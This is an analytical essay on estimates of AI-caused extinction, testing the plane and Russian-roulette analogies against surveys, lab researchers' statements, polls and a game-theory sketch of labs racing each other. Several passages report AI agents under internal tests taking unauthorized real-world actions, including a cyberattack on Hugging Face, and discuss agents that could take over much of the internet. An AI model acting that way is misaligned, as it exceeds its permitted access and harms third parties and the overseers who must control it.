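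Grace and colleagues describe the survey respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting," who may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's future. The chance of extinction depends partly on what governments and companies do, which a machine-learning researcher has no special ability to predict.

The researchers' forecasts about AI itself give some idea of how far to trust them. In 2023, they put a 50 percent chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by 2047. They put the same chance on machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. AI Impacts found a similar gap in 2016 and 2022.

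They also expected an AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before one could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, which they expected in the 2040s or later. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman 2026) recounts how an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Researchers had misjudged the timing of one of the most important developments in their field by about two decades.

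Researchers also sometimes seem to expect progress too soon. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, the later surveys gave later dates, which suggests that the first group was too optimistic about many of them. So we can't correct their answers about extinction by simply doubling or halving them. But if researchers can be wrong by decades about milestones in AI research, their estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe need a very wide margin of error.

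### The engineers who did build it

In September 2026, people who had worked inside the leading companies gave similar warnings. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends.

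The 10 percent figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Coxon didn't give a probability, but Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade." He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

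These statements fill some of the gaps in the original analogy. Both men worked at companies that build the most advanced systems, so "the engineers who built it" fairly describes Coxon at least, and Hubinger is something like the manufacturer's head of safety research. Hubinger's figure is for literal extinction only, while the survey question also included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which makes the answers hard to interpret. He also gave a reason for his concern, which survey respondents were not asked to do.

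His figure also has a deadline. The control question had none, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, calls his figure close to the question's 10 percent median. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 in 95 per year, ten times the annual rate of the same risk spread over a century. Coxon's deadline, the "end of the decade," is around 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs until 2036, not 2030 as Shendruk says.

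But two people who chose to speak out can't show how common their views are. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, supported them in a personal capacity and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." That is his impression and may be true at Anthropic, but AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference among conference authors. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously.

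Lambert also doubts that working at these companies makes people better forecasters. He describes a "religious energy" among their staff that he thinks distorts their view of technical progress. Many of them bet on AI early and, he admits, have been right repeatedly, but that doesn't guarantee they will be right about what comes next. His criticism is reasonable, but it applies to any profession whose members spend most of their time with one another, and the people who have worked on a plane for years usually know the most about it.

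Axios reports that many readers saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. It is hard to believe that Coxon had a financial motive, because he told Axios that he left before any of his equity vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was two months short. Giving up that equity is evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

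Neither man published a calculation. Hubinger's number is better informed than a typical survey answer, but it is still a personal judgment.

### Is 10 percent an engineering estimate?

Analysts can estimate the probability of a plane crash by dividing the number of past crashes by the number of flights, as Barnett does, or by measuring how often components fail and working out how those failures could combine, as manufacturers do for new designs. Nobody can do either for extinction caused by AI, because there is no base rate and no accepted list of component failures, let alone measured rates for them.

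The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probability estimates of human extinction from AI. In an essay that Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters of extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that only an expert's reputation backs their p(doom). Pooling the estimates doesn't help, she argues, because it turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number."

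She overstates her case about pooling guesses. Averaging can make noisy guesses more accurate, as Grace and colleagues note, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But errors that everyone shares don't cancel. If all 25 engineers have read the same alarming article, or all assume that somebody else has checked the wings, asking 2,500 engineers who had done the same would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Nobody can check which kind of error is larger in forecasts of extinction.

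An aircraft engineer who gives a 10 percent chance of a crash normally means, as a passenger would assume, that about one in ten such planes will crash. An AI researcher who gives the same figure may mean only that disaster is a real possibility and that they can't honestly give a lower number. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology."

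The analogy can be restated to meet this objection. When engineers can't say whether a plane is safe, passengers don't assume that it is. In FAA certification, the manufacturer has to provide "convincing evidence" that a catastrophic failure isn't expected in service, and a calculation alone is generally not enough. If engineers had no basis for estimating the chance of a crash, that would therefore be a reason to keep the plane on the ground.

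Aviation has a procedure for risks that nobody can calculate. The FAA accepts that an emergency evacuation can unfold in too many ways to put a probability on failures of some evacuation equipment, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. By the same reasoning, there could be a good case for AI safety requirements even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the numbers.

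This reply depends on the rule that a builder must show a product is safe before selling it. People have chosen that rule for aircraft, but they don't apply it to everything. Nobody had to prove that the printing press or the internet wouldn't end civilization, and requiring builders to rule out every imaginable disaster would stop any new technology. So the reply needs some positive reason to think that AI could kill everyone. The surveys supply part of that reason by showing that many people in the field take the possibility seriously. The rest has to come from arguments about how AI could do it, which neither the surveys nor the plane analogy provides.

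### No such plane exists yet

Another objection is that nobody has built the plane. The survey's respondents were judging future machines, and the plan Hubinger lacks is for superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

Klainerman, a mathematician, doubts that AI is close to improving itself without human help, which is how many people expect superintelligence to come about. He grants that existing systems can improve parts of their own software, but he compares the field to attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell and still can't assemble one that works. He thinks those who predict runaway self-improvement should explain how it would produce new ideas, not just faster work within existing ones. This is a serious challenge to one route to catastrophe, but it has less force against others, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon.

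In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport also doubts that today's approach can lead to superintelligence on its own. He is referring to *agents*, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. Newport thinks most agents are harmless, but he worries about those with hacking tools, few restrictions and days to run without supervision. In the plane analogy, most of the fleet is fine and the danger comes from one experimental model. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing the dangerous agents with almost no loss of revenue.

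That model has already misbehaved in testing. Nolan reports that AI systems under internal tests at both companies took unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Lambert thinks the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, using skills nobody knew they had. Even if he is right, the builders failed to predict what their prototype would do. A test result like this would make aircraft engineers delay the next, more powerful version until they understood it, though it is far from evidence that AI will cause extinction.

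The objection shows that "would you get on?" is the wrong question, since nobody can board a plane that is still being designed, but it doesn't show that the warning is premature. Regulators begin examining an aircraft long before it carries passengers, because changing a design is easier than recalling a fleet. It would be better to ask the engineers whether they know how to make the finished plane safe. Hubinger said that Anthropic doesn't know how to make superintelligence safe.

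### Guessing either way

Grace defends the survey without claiming that its estimates are accurate. In the FAQ for AI Impacts, she writes that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a good reason to relax. The survey shows that it's false, whether the right figure is 2 percent or 20.

She also argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides to speed up or regulate a technology is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, whether or not it writes the numbers down. She thinks that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

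This is a good reply to anyone who treats "no reliable estimate" as if it meant "no risk," which is itself a confident guess. It is less persuasive as a defense of the percentages. A skeptic can agree that every policy rests on a guess and still object that "10 percent" sounds like a measurement, especially in a comparison with air travel, where people are used to figures based on millions of flights. Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problem rather than acting on the exact numbers.

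## How does the Russian-roulette comparison differ?

In Russian roulette, a player loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at their own head. The chance of death is one in six, or 16.7 percent, which anyone can check by counting the chambers. Some writers compare AI to the game because an estimate of the danger is near one in six, while others have no particular number in mind and use it to accuse someone of recklessness. Both uses are harsher than the plane comparison, because engineers can make a doubtful plane acceptable by inspecting and repairing it, but checking that the revolver works doesn't make Russian roulette acceptable.

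### From the Cold War to *The Precipice*

Much of the comparison's history concerns nuclear war. In a 2012 letter in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the astronomer Martin Rees compared the Cold War to Russian roulette "with one or two bullets in the barrel." President Kennedy had at one stage estimated the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Rees wrote that he would not have accepted a one-in-six chance of such a disaster, even if the alternative had been a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

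Rees had already used Russian roulette in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, where he said a gamble at those odds would be "blazingly foolish" for anyone unless they placed very little value on life. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020) paired that passage with a new estimate by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in six. Tom Chivers, reviewing Ord's book for *The Spectator*, also described the figure as Russian roulette.

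Ord's one in six covers every existential risk, including engineered pandemics (1 in 30) and climate change (1 in 1,000). His figure for AI alone is 1 in 10, equivalent to one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explains that he sees about a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10 percent. Anyone who quotes one in six as his estimate of the risk from AI therefore overstates it by two thirds.

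### The survey's one in six

The number appeared again in January 2024, when Grace and colleagues published the results of the 2023 survey. A newsletter, The AI Daily Brief (2024), quoted a post that gave the "average AI researcher" a 16 percent estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, and called this "literal Russian Roulette odds." Scientific American noted that newspaper headlines that month mostly gave a much lower figure, 5 percent.

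Both figures come from the general extinction question, which had a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5. The post's arithmetic is fine. With 1,321 answers, the mean has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, which includes the 16.7 percent risk of Russian roulette. But the match is partly luck, because the means for the survey's other three questions about catastrophe ranged from one in eleven to nearly one in five, and none matched the odds of a six-chamber revolver. In its FAQ, AI Impacts summarizes the three extinction questions by their medians, which are either 5 percent, equivalent to one bullet in 20 chambers, or 10 percent.

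The mean is so much higher than the median because an answer can be at most 5 points below 5 percent but as much as 95 points above it. Half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must have contributed at least 13.7 points, so their average answer was at least 27 percent.

Grace and colleagues also report an *interquartile range* of 19 points, which is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the ranked list and the answer three quarters of the way up. The lower answer must be between zero and the median of 5, so the upper one is between 19 and 24 percent. At least a quarter of the respondents therefore thought the odds were worse than Russian roulette, and half thought they were far better. At most about a quarter gave answers in between, and many of those probably wrote 10.

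Hardly any researcher matches the "average AI researcher" who sees a one-in-six chance, though the mean can still be a reasonable guide to a decision. The post also left out disempowerment, as Harris had done on stage. The newsletter wrongly reported that 58 percent of researchers gave "approximately" a 5 percent chance, when 58 percent gave 5 percent or more.

### Russell's charge

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose genie comparison AI Impacts quoted in its questionnaire, compares AI development to Russian roulette without relying on the one-in-six odds. On 17 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he told the news agency AFP that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). Russell mainly blamed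 governments. A headline a day later, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), shifted the blame to the executives, whom Russell had partly excused. He believes that each of the leading chief executives "wants to disarm" but can't do it alone, because investors would fire them.

He made a similar remark on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. According to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a summary of the episode, the remark came with estimates of extinction risk from two heads of AI companies: 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 30 percent from Elon Musk. Those risks are equivalent to 1.5 and 1.8 bullets in a six-chamber revolver.

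Russell has also used the plane analogy. Fortune (2023) reported that in September 2023 he asked an audience whether they would like to get on "a plane that no one has ever tested," and added that even sandwiches are more regulated than AI. He was objecting then that nobody had tested the product, which a regulator could fix by requiring tests. By 2026 he was objecting that governments allowed the game of Russian roulette at all, and AFP described him as wanting them to "pull the brakes."

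Jacob Coxon's accusation on leaving Anthropic that September was slightly milder, since gamblers hope to win something. He said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives," a phrase Chivers (2026) used in the headline *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Franzen (2026) responded to the alarm that followed in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, saying that he worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. If he is right, roulette is the wrong comparison, because people would be choosing whom to harm rather than leaving it to chance.

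### Odds, prizes and refusal

The biggest difference is that a Russian-roulette player can't improve the odds after the spin, while the risk from AI depends on what people do. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), a conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill, Ord said that his estimate of one in six already assumes a good chance that humanity will "get our act together" later in the century. If he knew that it wouldn't, he would say one in three or one in two, the equivalent of two or three bullets. He called all these numbers "very rough." The plane is a better comparison here because mechanics can make a plane safer.

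Russian roulette also has no equivalent of the plane's destination. The most a player can win is a bet, and Rees argued that the stakes would have to be "astonishingly high" to justify playing. Some people think the stakes with AI are that high. In the 2023 survey, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Even among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good one. The comparison leaves out these possible benefits, so it makes the question of whether they are worth the risk seem absurd and can't help anyone answer it.

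Finally, a player can put the gun down and be safe, but an AI company that stops is still at risk if its competitors carry on, which is Russell's point about disarming. Most of the people at risk aren't the ones building AI. Stopping may also have a downside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the roulette comparison because people will still die of other causes if no one builds advanced AI.

Russian roulette does fit AI development in one important way, which is that the risk can be repeated. A flight ends when the plane lands, but a player who hears a click can pull the trigger again, just as AI companies keep releasing new models.

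### Pulling the trigger again

If the player spins the cylinder before every pull, each pull has the same one-in-six chance of being fatal, whatever happened before. The chance of surviving *n* pulls is 5/6 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of dying at some point is

P(death within *n* pulls) = 1 − (5/6)ⁿ

This comes to 17 percent after one pull, 31 percent after two, 52 percent after four and 84 percent after ten.

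Hellman (2022), a professor at Stanford, applies this reasoning to nuclear war in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He estimates that the risk of a major nuclear war was around 1 percent a year before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and he compares this to pulling the trigger once about every fifteen years. (Eighteen would be closer, but he means the 1 percent only as an order of magnitude.) The gun doesn't fire five times out of six, but he argues that a major nuclear war will eventually happen if countries never change their approach.

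Ord makes the same argument about centuries. At one in six per century, the chance of a catastrophe passes one half within four hundred years, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that "you just can't survive that many centuries with a risk like this." *The Precipice* calls the situation "unsustainable." People may reduce the risk in time, so Ord doesn't predict that humanity will keep running it until it dies out. He also accepts that the period could last a very long time if the risk were only 1 percent per century, which would add up to slightly less than 10 percent over ten centuries.

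For AI, it is harder to say what counts as a pull of the trigger. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Гра в рулетку з суперінтелектом* ("A game of roulette with superintelligence," 2026) treats every update to an AI model as a risk to civilization. The survey's 16 percent does not apply to each update separately, because AI Impacts asked about all future AI advances together. If ten major releases shared a total risk of 16.2 percent equally, each would carry about 1.8 percent, rather than one in six.

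Humanity's survival so far also rules out a one-in-six risk per release. Kauk alone questioned 241 language models. If each release had been a separate pull of the trigger, the chance of surviving even the first 25 would have been about 1 percent. Hellman uses this kind of argument to show that the yearly risk of nuclear war can't have been as high as 10 percent, because the chance of sixty years without one would then have been 1 in 400. For the 241 models, any risk above about 1.2 percent per release would have made survival less than 5 percent likely. That limit is too low, because many of the models are closely related and don't count as separate tests.

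### One gun or many?

The formula also assumes that the player learns nothing about the next pull from surviving the last one. This is true if the player spins the cylinder before each pull, but the same few companies build successive AI models by similar methods. The releases may therefore all be dangerous or all be fairly safe, depending on whether something about those methods is dangerous.

Suppose a player picks up a revolver that somebody else has prepared. There is a one-in-three chance that it contains three bullets and a two-in-three chance that it is empty. The player spins before each pull but always uses the same gun. The first pull is exactly as dangerous as ordinary Russian roulette:

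1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

After one click, the gun is more likely to be empty than it was before the pull. Of every six players who start, one dies on the first pull, one survives with a loaded gun and four survive with an empty one. The chance that a survivor's gun is loaded drops from one in three to one in five, and the risk of the next pull drops from 17 percent to 10 percent. After a second click, that risk is under 6 percent. However long the game goes on, the total risk never exceeds one in three, because two thirds of the guns are empty.

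A player who uses a six-chamber revolver with one bullet and doesn't spin again is in the opposite position. Each click uses up an empty chamber, so the next pull is more dangerous than the last, and the sixth is certain to be fatal.

| Pulls | Chance of death, new spin each time | Chance of death, no new spin | Chance of death, same gun, loaded or empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
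| 2 | 31% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 67% | 31% |
| 6 | 67% | 100% | 33% |

All three games start with a one-in-six risk of death, but after six pulls the total risk ranges from 33 percent to 100 percent. Anyone adding up the risk of many AI releases has to decide which game the releases resemble.

For models of similar ability, the shared gun seems closer to the truth than a fresh spin. Millions of people have used chatbots for years without anything like an extinction, which is good evidence that another chatbot of the same kind won't cause one. But developers keep making models more capable. If only a model far beyond today's could kill everyone, all the pulls so far have been with an empty gun, and someone may load it before a later one. Surviving the earlier pulls would then be little evidence that the more capable model is safe.

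How much people can learn from one model about the next also depends on whether they understand the first one. In the 2023 survey, 69 percent of the researchers thought it likely that some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would frequently surprise people with their behavior. Only 20 percent gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI's choices.

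AI development has one advantage over every version of the game, which is that real technologies produce near misses, while a revolver's click doesn't reveal how close the bullet was. Hellman uses near misses as evidence, along with the fact of survival. He puts the risk that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to full-scale nuclear war above 10 percent, and argues that nobody should expect to survive many crises like it. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face during internal tests gave their developers a similar warning, with much less at stake. People can learn from such incidents in time only if dangerous models fail in small ways before they fail in a large one.

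In an interview with Ord, Fitch distinguishes *state risks*, which people should deal with as fast as possible, from *transition risks*, which they should manage with care. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, as with Hellman's yearly chance of nuclear war. A transition risk comes from passing from one situation to another, as with Ord's estimate for AI. In Russian-roulette terms, people have an even chance of building the gun this century, and if they do, they pull the trigger once, with a one-in-five chance that it fires. A long run of harmless chatbots does little to change that one-in-five chance.

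## Who are the passengers and who are the pilots?

Everyone alive is a passenger, and the pilots are the heads of a few companies, some of whom have put the chance of disaster at 20 or 25 percent and are building AI anyway. This is easy to miss in Harris's question, which is about a traveler deciding alone at the gate, who can avoid a crash by not boarding. Refusing to use AI doesn't make anyone safer from an AI catastrophe.

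### Nobody can stay at the gate

In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 27 percent of Americans said they had never used AI tools, down from 33 percent a year earlier. In the analogy, these people turned down the flight, but an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. They are more like people who live under a flight path and can die in a crash without being on the plane.

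The analogy fails as a guide to individual choice. A listener who answers "no" to boarding and cancels a ChatGPT subscription loses whatever benefit the product gave without noticeably changing the risk, so from a purely selfish point of view, refusing is slightly worse than boarding.

The analogy works better as a question about what risk a public would authorize. If almost nobody would choose to board, whoever puts people on the plane needs a very good justification. Harris made this argument himself in November 2025, on The Diary Of A CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* Speaking of a decision made on behalf of eight billion people, he said, "We didn't consent to have six people make that decision."

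Consent can't require everyone to agree. Airliners fly over the houses of people who never approved the route, and if each of them had a veto, there would be no airports. Governments set the acceptable risk on their behalf, and voters can replace the government. Grounding the plane also affects people who want to fly, such as patients hoping AI will lead to a cure.

Some passengers can't vote. Children will live with the result longest. Future people are the largest group with a stake in it, but they can't be polled. Ramanathan's point about sending grandchildren on the plane applies here too.

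The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants public consent to be a condition for developing superintelligence. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban, to be lifted only once there is both broad scientific agreement that the work is safe and "strong public buy-in." It didn't specify how strong the buy-in must be. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that over 50,000 people signed the statement.

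### What the passengers have said

Most Americans want AI to move more slowly, but most don't want to stop it. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar poll that The Associated Press and the research organization NORC published in October. A memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) gives an Ipsos result from March. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, who had to choose between pairs of policies.

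| Poll, 2026 | What people could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | AI is advancing too quickly / at about the right pace / too slowly / not sure | 63% / 19% / 2% / 16% |
| Ipsos, March | Agree that AI development needs to slow down | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory safety standards / no regulation | 78% / 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Safety standards / a ban on more powerful systems | 66% / 21% |
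| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban / no regulation | 63% / 17% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |

The share saying "too fast" was almost the same in February and October, although Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's figure had put extinction in the news between the two polls. Only Pew's results include people who were "not sure," so the polls can't be compared closely enough to prove that the warnings had no effect.

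The June poll is the most useful for the analogy. Support for some kind of ban was 21 percent when the alternative was safety standards and 63 percent when it was no regulation. Harris gave his audience only two options, getting on the plane or staying off. Most of these voters chose safety standards, the equivalent of inspecting the plane, when they had that option. A September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

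None of these questions includes a probability of extinction, so the answers don't show whether people would accept a 10 percent risk. People may want AI to slow down for reasons other than extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. A Minnesota truck driver told the AP that his main concern was losing his job.

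The respondents are also all American adults, and the United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. If the passengers are "all of humanity," as the *New York Times* essay put it, these polls exclude most of them.

### Pilots who expect trouble

Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly." In another interview, he put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Soares's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It*, quotes this remark and similar ones by other AI builders. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Shortly before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman said superhuman machine intelligence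 was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Amodei's words don't necessarily mean extinction, so people who list his 25 percent as an extinction estimate claim more than he did. His figure is still extraordinarily high for someone building AI. According to the supplement, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and Amodei's figure is 25,000 times that limit.

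Amodei (2026) has since argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk "very small." He rejects the picture of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

This is compatible with his 25 percent if he doubts that people will make the right choices. Suppose the risk is 1 percent if they do and 50 percent if they don't. An overall risk of 25 percent then implies that he gives them only about an even chance of choosing right. A pilot with these views thinks the plane is safe if everyone in the cockpit flies it well, but isn't sure that they will.

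### The 80/20 gamble

Harris said on The Diary Of A CEO that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies had weighed a 20 percent chance that everyone dies against an 80 percent chance of utopia, and had said he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia."

The sourcing is poor. Harris named neither the man nor the company, and his wording leaves it unclear whether he heard the remark himself. The host, Steven Bartlett, replied that it was "almost verbatim" what a friend had told him about a conversation with the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world." Bartlett's account is weak confirmation because it is second-hand and both stories could come from the same conversation. At best, they are evidence about one or two people, not about AI executives in general.

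Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has said something comparable in public, where anyone can check it. He has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and in June 2025 he said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." His position differs somewhat from the co-founder's bargain because he also thought a good outcome was most likely.

If the co-founder did say it, his reasoning would be less strange if he were the only person at risk. A very sick patient might reasonably agree to an operation with a 20 percent chance of death, but a surgeon who performed it on everyone in the waiting room without asking would be a criminal, however good the other 80 percent of outcomes looked. "You do not get to make that choice," as Harris put it.

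Airline passengers usually find it reassuring that the pilot is on board and wants to live. AI executives are on board too, but they stand to gain far more than most passengers if the flight goes well. Harris thinks some of them also hope that AI will let them live forever.

### Why they fly anyway

Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized it was happening with or without him, and then decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

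Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its work as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Raskin described this attitude more critically in June 2026, on Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, saying that people in Silicon Valley commonly believe "we have better values than everyone else" and therefore have a moral duty to build AI.

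The benefits of AI matter too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also fears that if companies like his don't build AI, authoritarian governments will.

All these reasons except the benefits depend on what the other pilots do. If nobody else were building advanced AI, Musk couldn't say it was happening anyway, and Anthropic would have no careless rival to stay ahead of. Each company can truthfully cite the others as a reason to keep building, and together they create the situation they all complain about. Harris says that when builders and investors all believe the race is inevitable, their belief "co-creates the inevitability." Raskin asks "have we even tried?" when anyone calls it inevitable.

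The benefits of AI don't fully explain the speed of its development. They would be a reason to build it even if only one company could, but a company without rivals could take more time over safety.

China is the hardest case. Harris argues that people who worry about China building AI first have switched assumptions without noticing. They start by agreeing that the technology is uncontrollable, then imagine China building a version it can control. He says the Chinese Communist Party cares about control above all, so it has no more use for an uncontrollable AI than anyone else. This argument is good for superintelligence but weaker for less advanced systems, which a government might control well enough to use as weapons, and nobody knows in advance at what point control would fail.

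Harris also cited the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Bartlett responded with climate change, where economic incentives outweighed decades of warnings. Bartlett's comparison seems closer, because manufacturers had substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas AI companies expect enormous profits from the systems that worry people.

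### Two labs

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a *prisoner's dilemma*, a term from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, but when both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Here is an invented example with two labs. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that finishes ahead gets 100 and a lab that finishes behind gets 20. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing ahead, which is worth 60. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Its probability is 5 percent if both labs go slowly, 10 percent if one races and 20 percent if both do. Multiplying each prize by the chance of surviving to enjoy it gives these payoffs, with Lab A's first:

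| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 57, 57 | 18, 90 |
| **Lab A races** | 90, 18 | 48, 48 |

If B slows, A gets 90 by racing and 57 by slowing. If B races, A gets 48 by racing and 18 by slowing. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. They get 48 each, although each would have gotten 57 if both had slowed. The passengers' risk rises from 5 percent to 20 percent, and the table doesn't include their losses.

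The example assumes that a lab loses only its prize in a catastrophe. If the labs' leaders counted a catastrophe as a loss of 700, seven times as bad as winning is good, each would do better to slow down, no matter what the other did. So a race between two labs suggests that their leaders either don't give the catastrophe that much weight or don't believe their own estimates.

A third possibility is that each lab thinks its own decision hardly matters. Suppose B is racing, and A's racing too raises the risk only from 19 to 20 percent. Even with a loss of 700, A does better by racing (−92, compared with about −117). This becomes more plausible as the number of labs grows. The supplement to Soares's book describes an OpenAI researcher who might reason this way, expecting Google to destroy the world if OpenAI doesn't. But the supplement treats such explanations as overdone and puts more weight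 on people in the field having grown used to extreme risks.

An agreement would solve the problem if each lab could check that the other was keeping to it. Neither lab could then race alone, so they would be choosing between 57 each and 48 each. Without a way to check, both would have a reason to cheat.

### Crew members who want to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier." They warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

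thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Many were nervous about being identified, or at least preferred not to be: a copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 267 anonymous names out of 1,134. An early count put the signers at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These are small shares, but they include salespeople and lawyers in the total, and an employee who didn't sign may still have agreed.

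In the analogy, the signers are part of the crew, and they want the plane to have working brakes before anyone decides whether to use them. They were not asking for an immediate slowdown, but some would go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down." His colleague Geoff Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder. Soares thought the letter was too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge, "it'd be closed immediately."

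By September Amodei wanted to slow AI development. He gave two reasons in the first of his essays on pacing: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. In June he had already argued, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the most advanced models should have to pass technical tests and audits, as airplanes do.

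His November essay proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. Those evaluators could check whether labs are keeping an agreement with each other. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that he suggested letting the government block training or releases.

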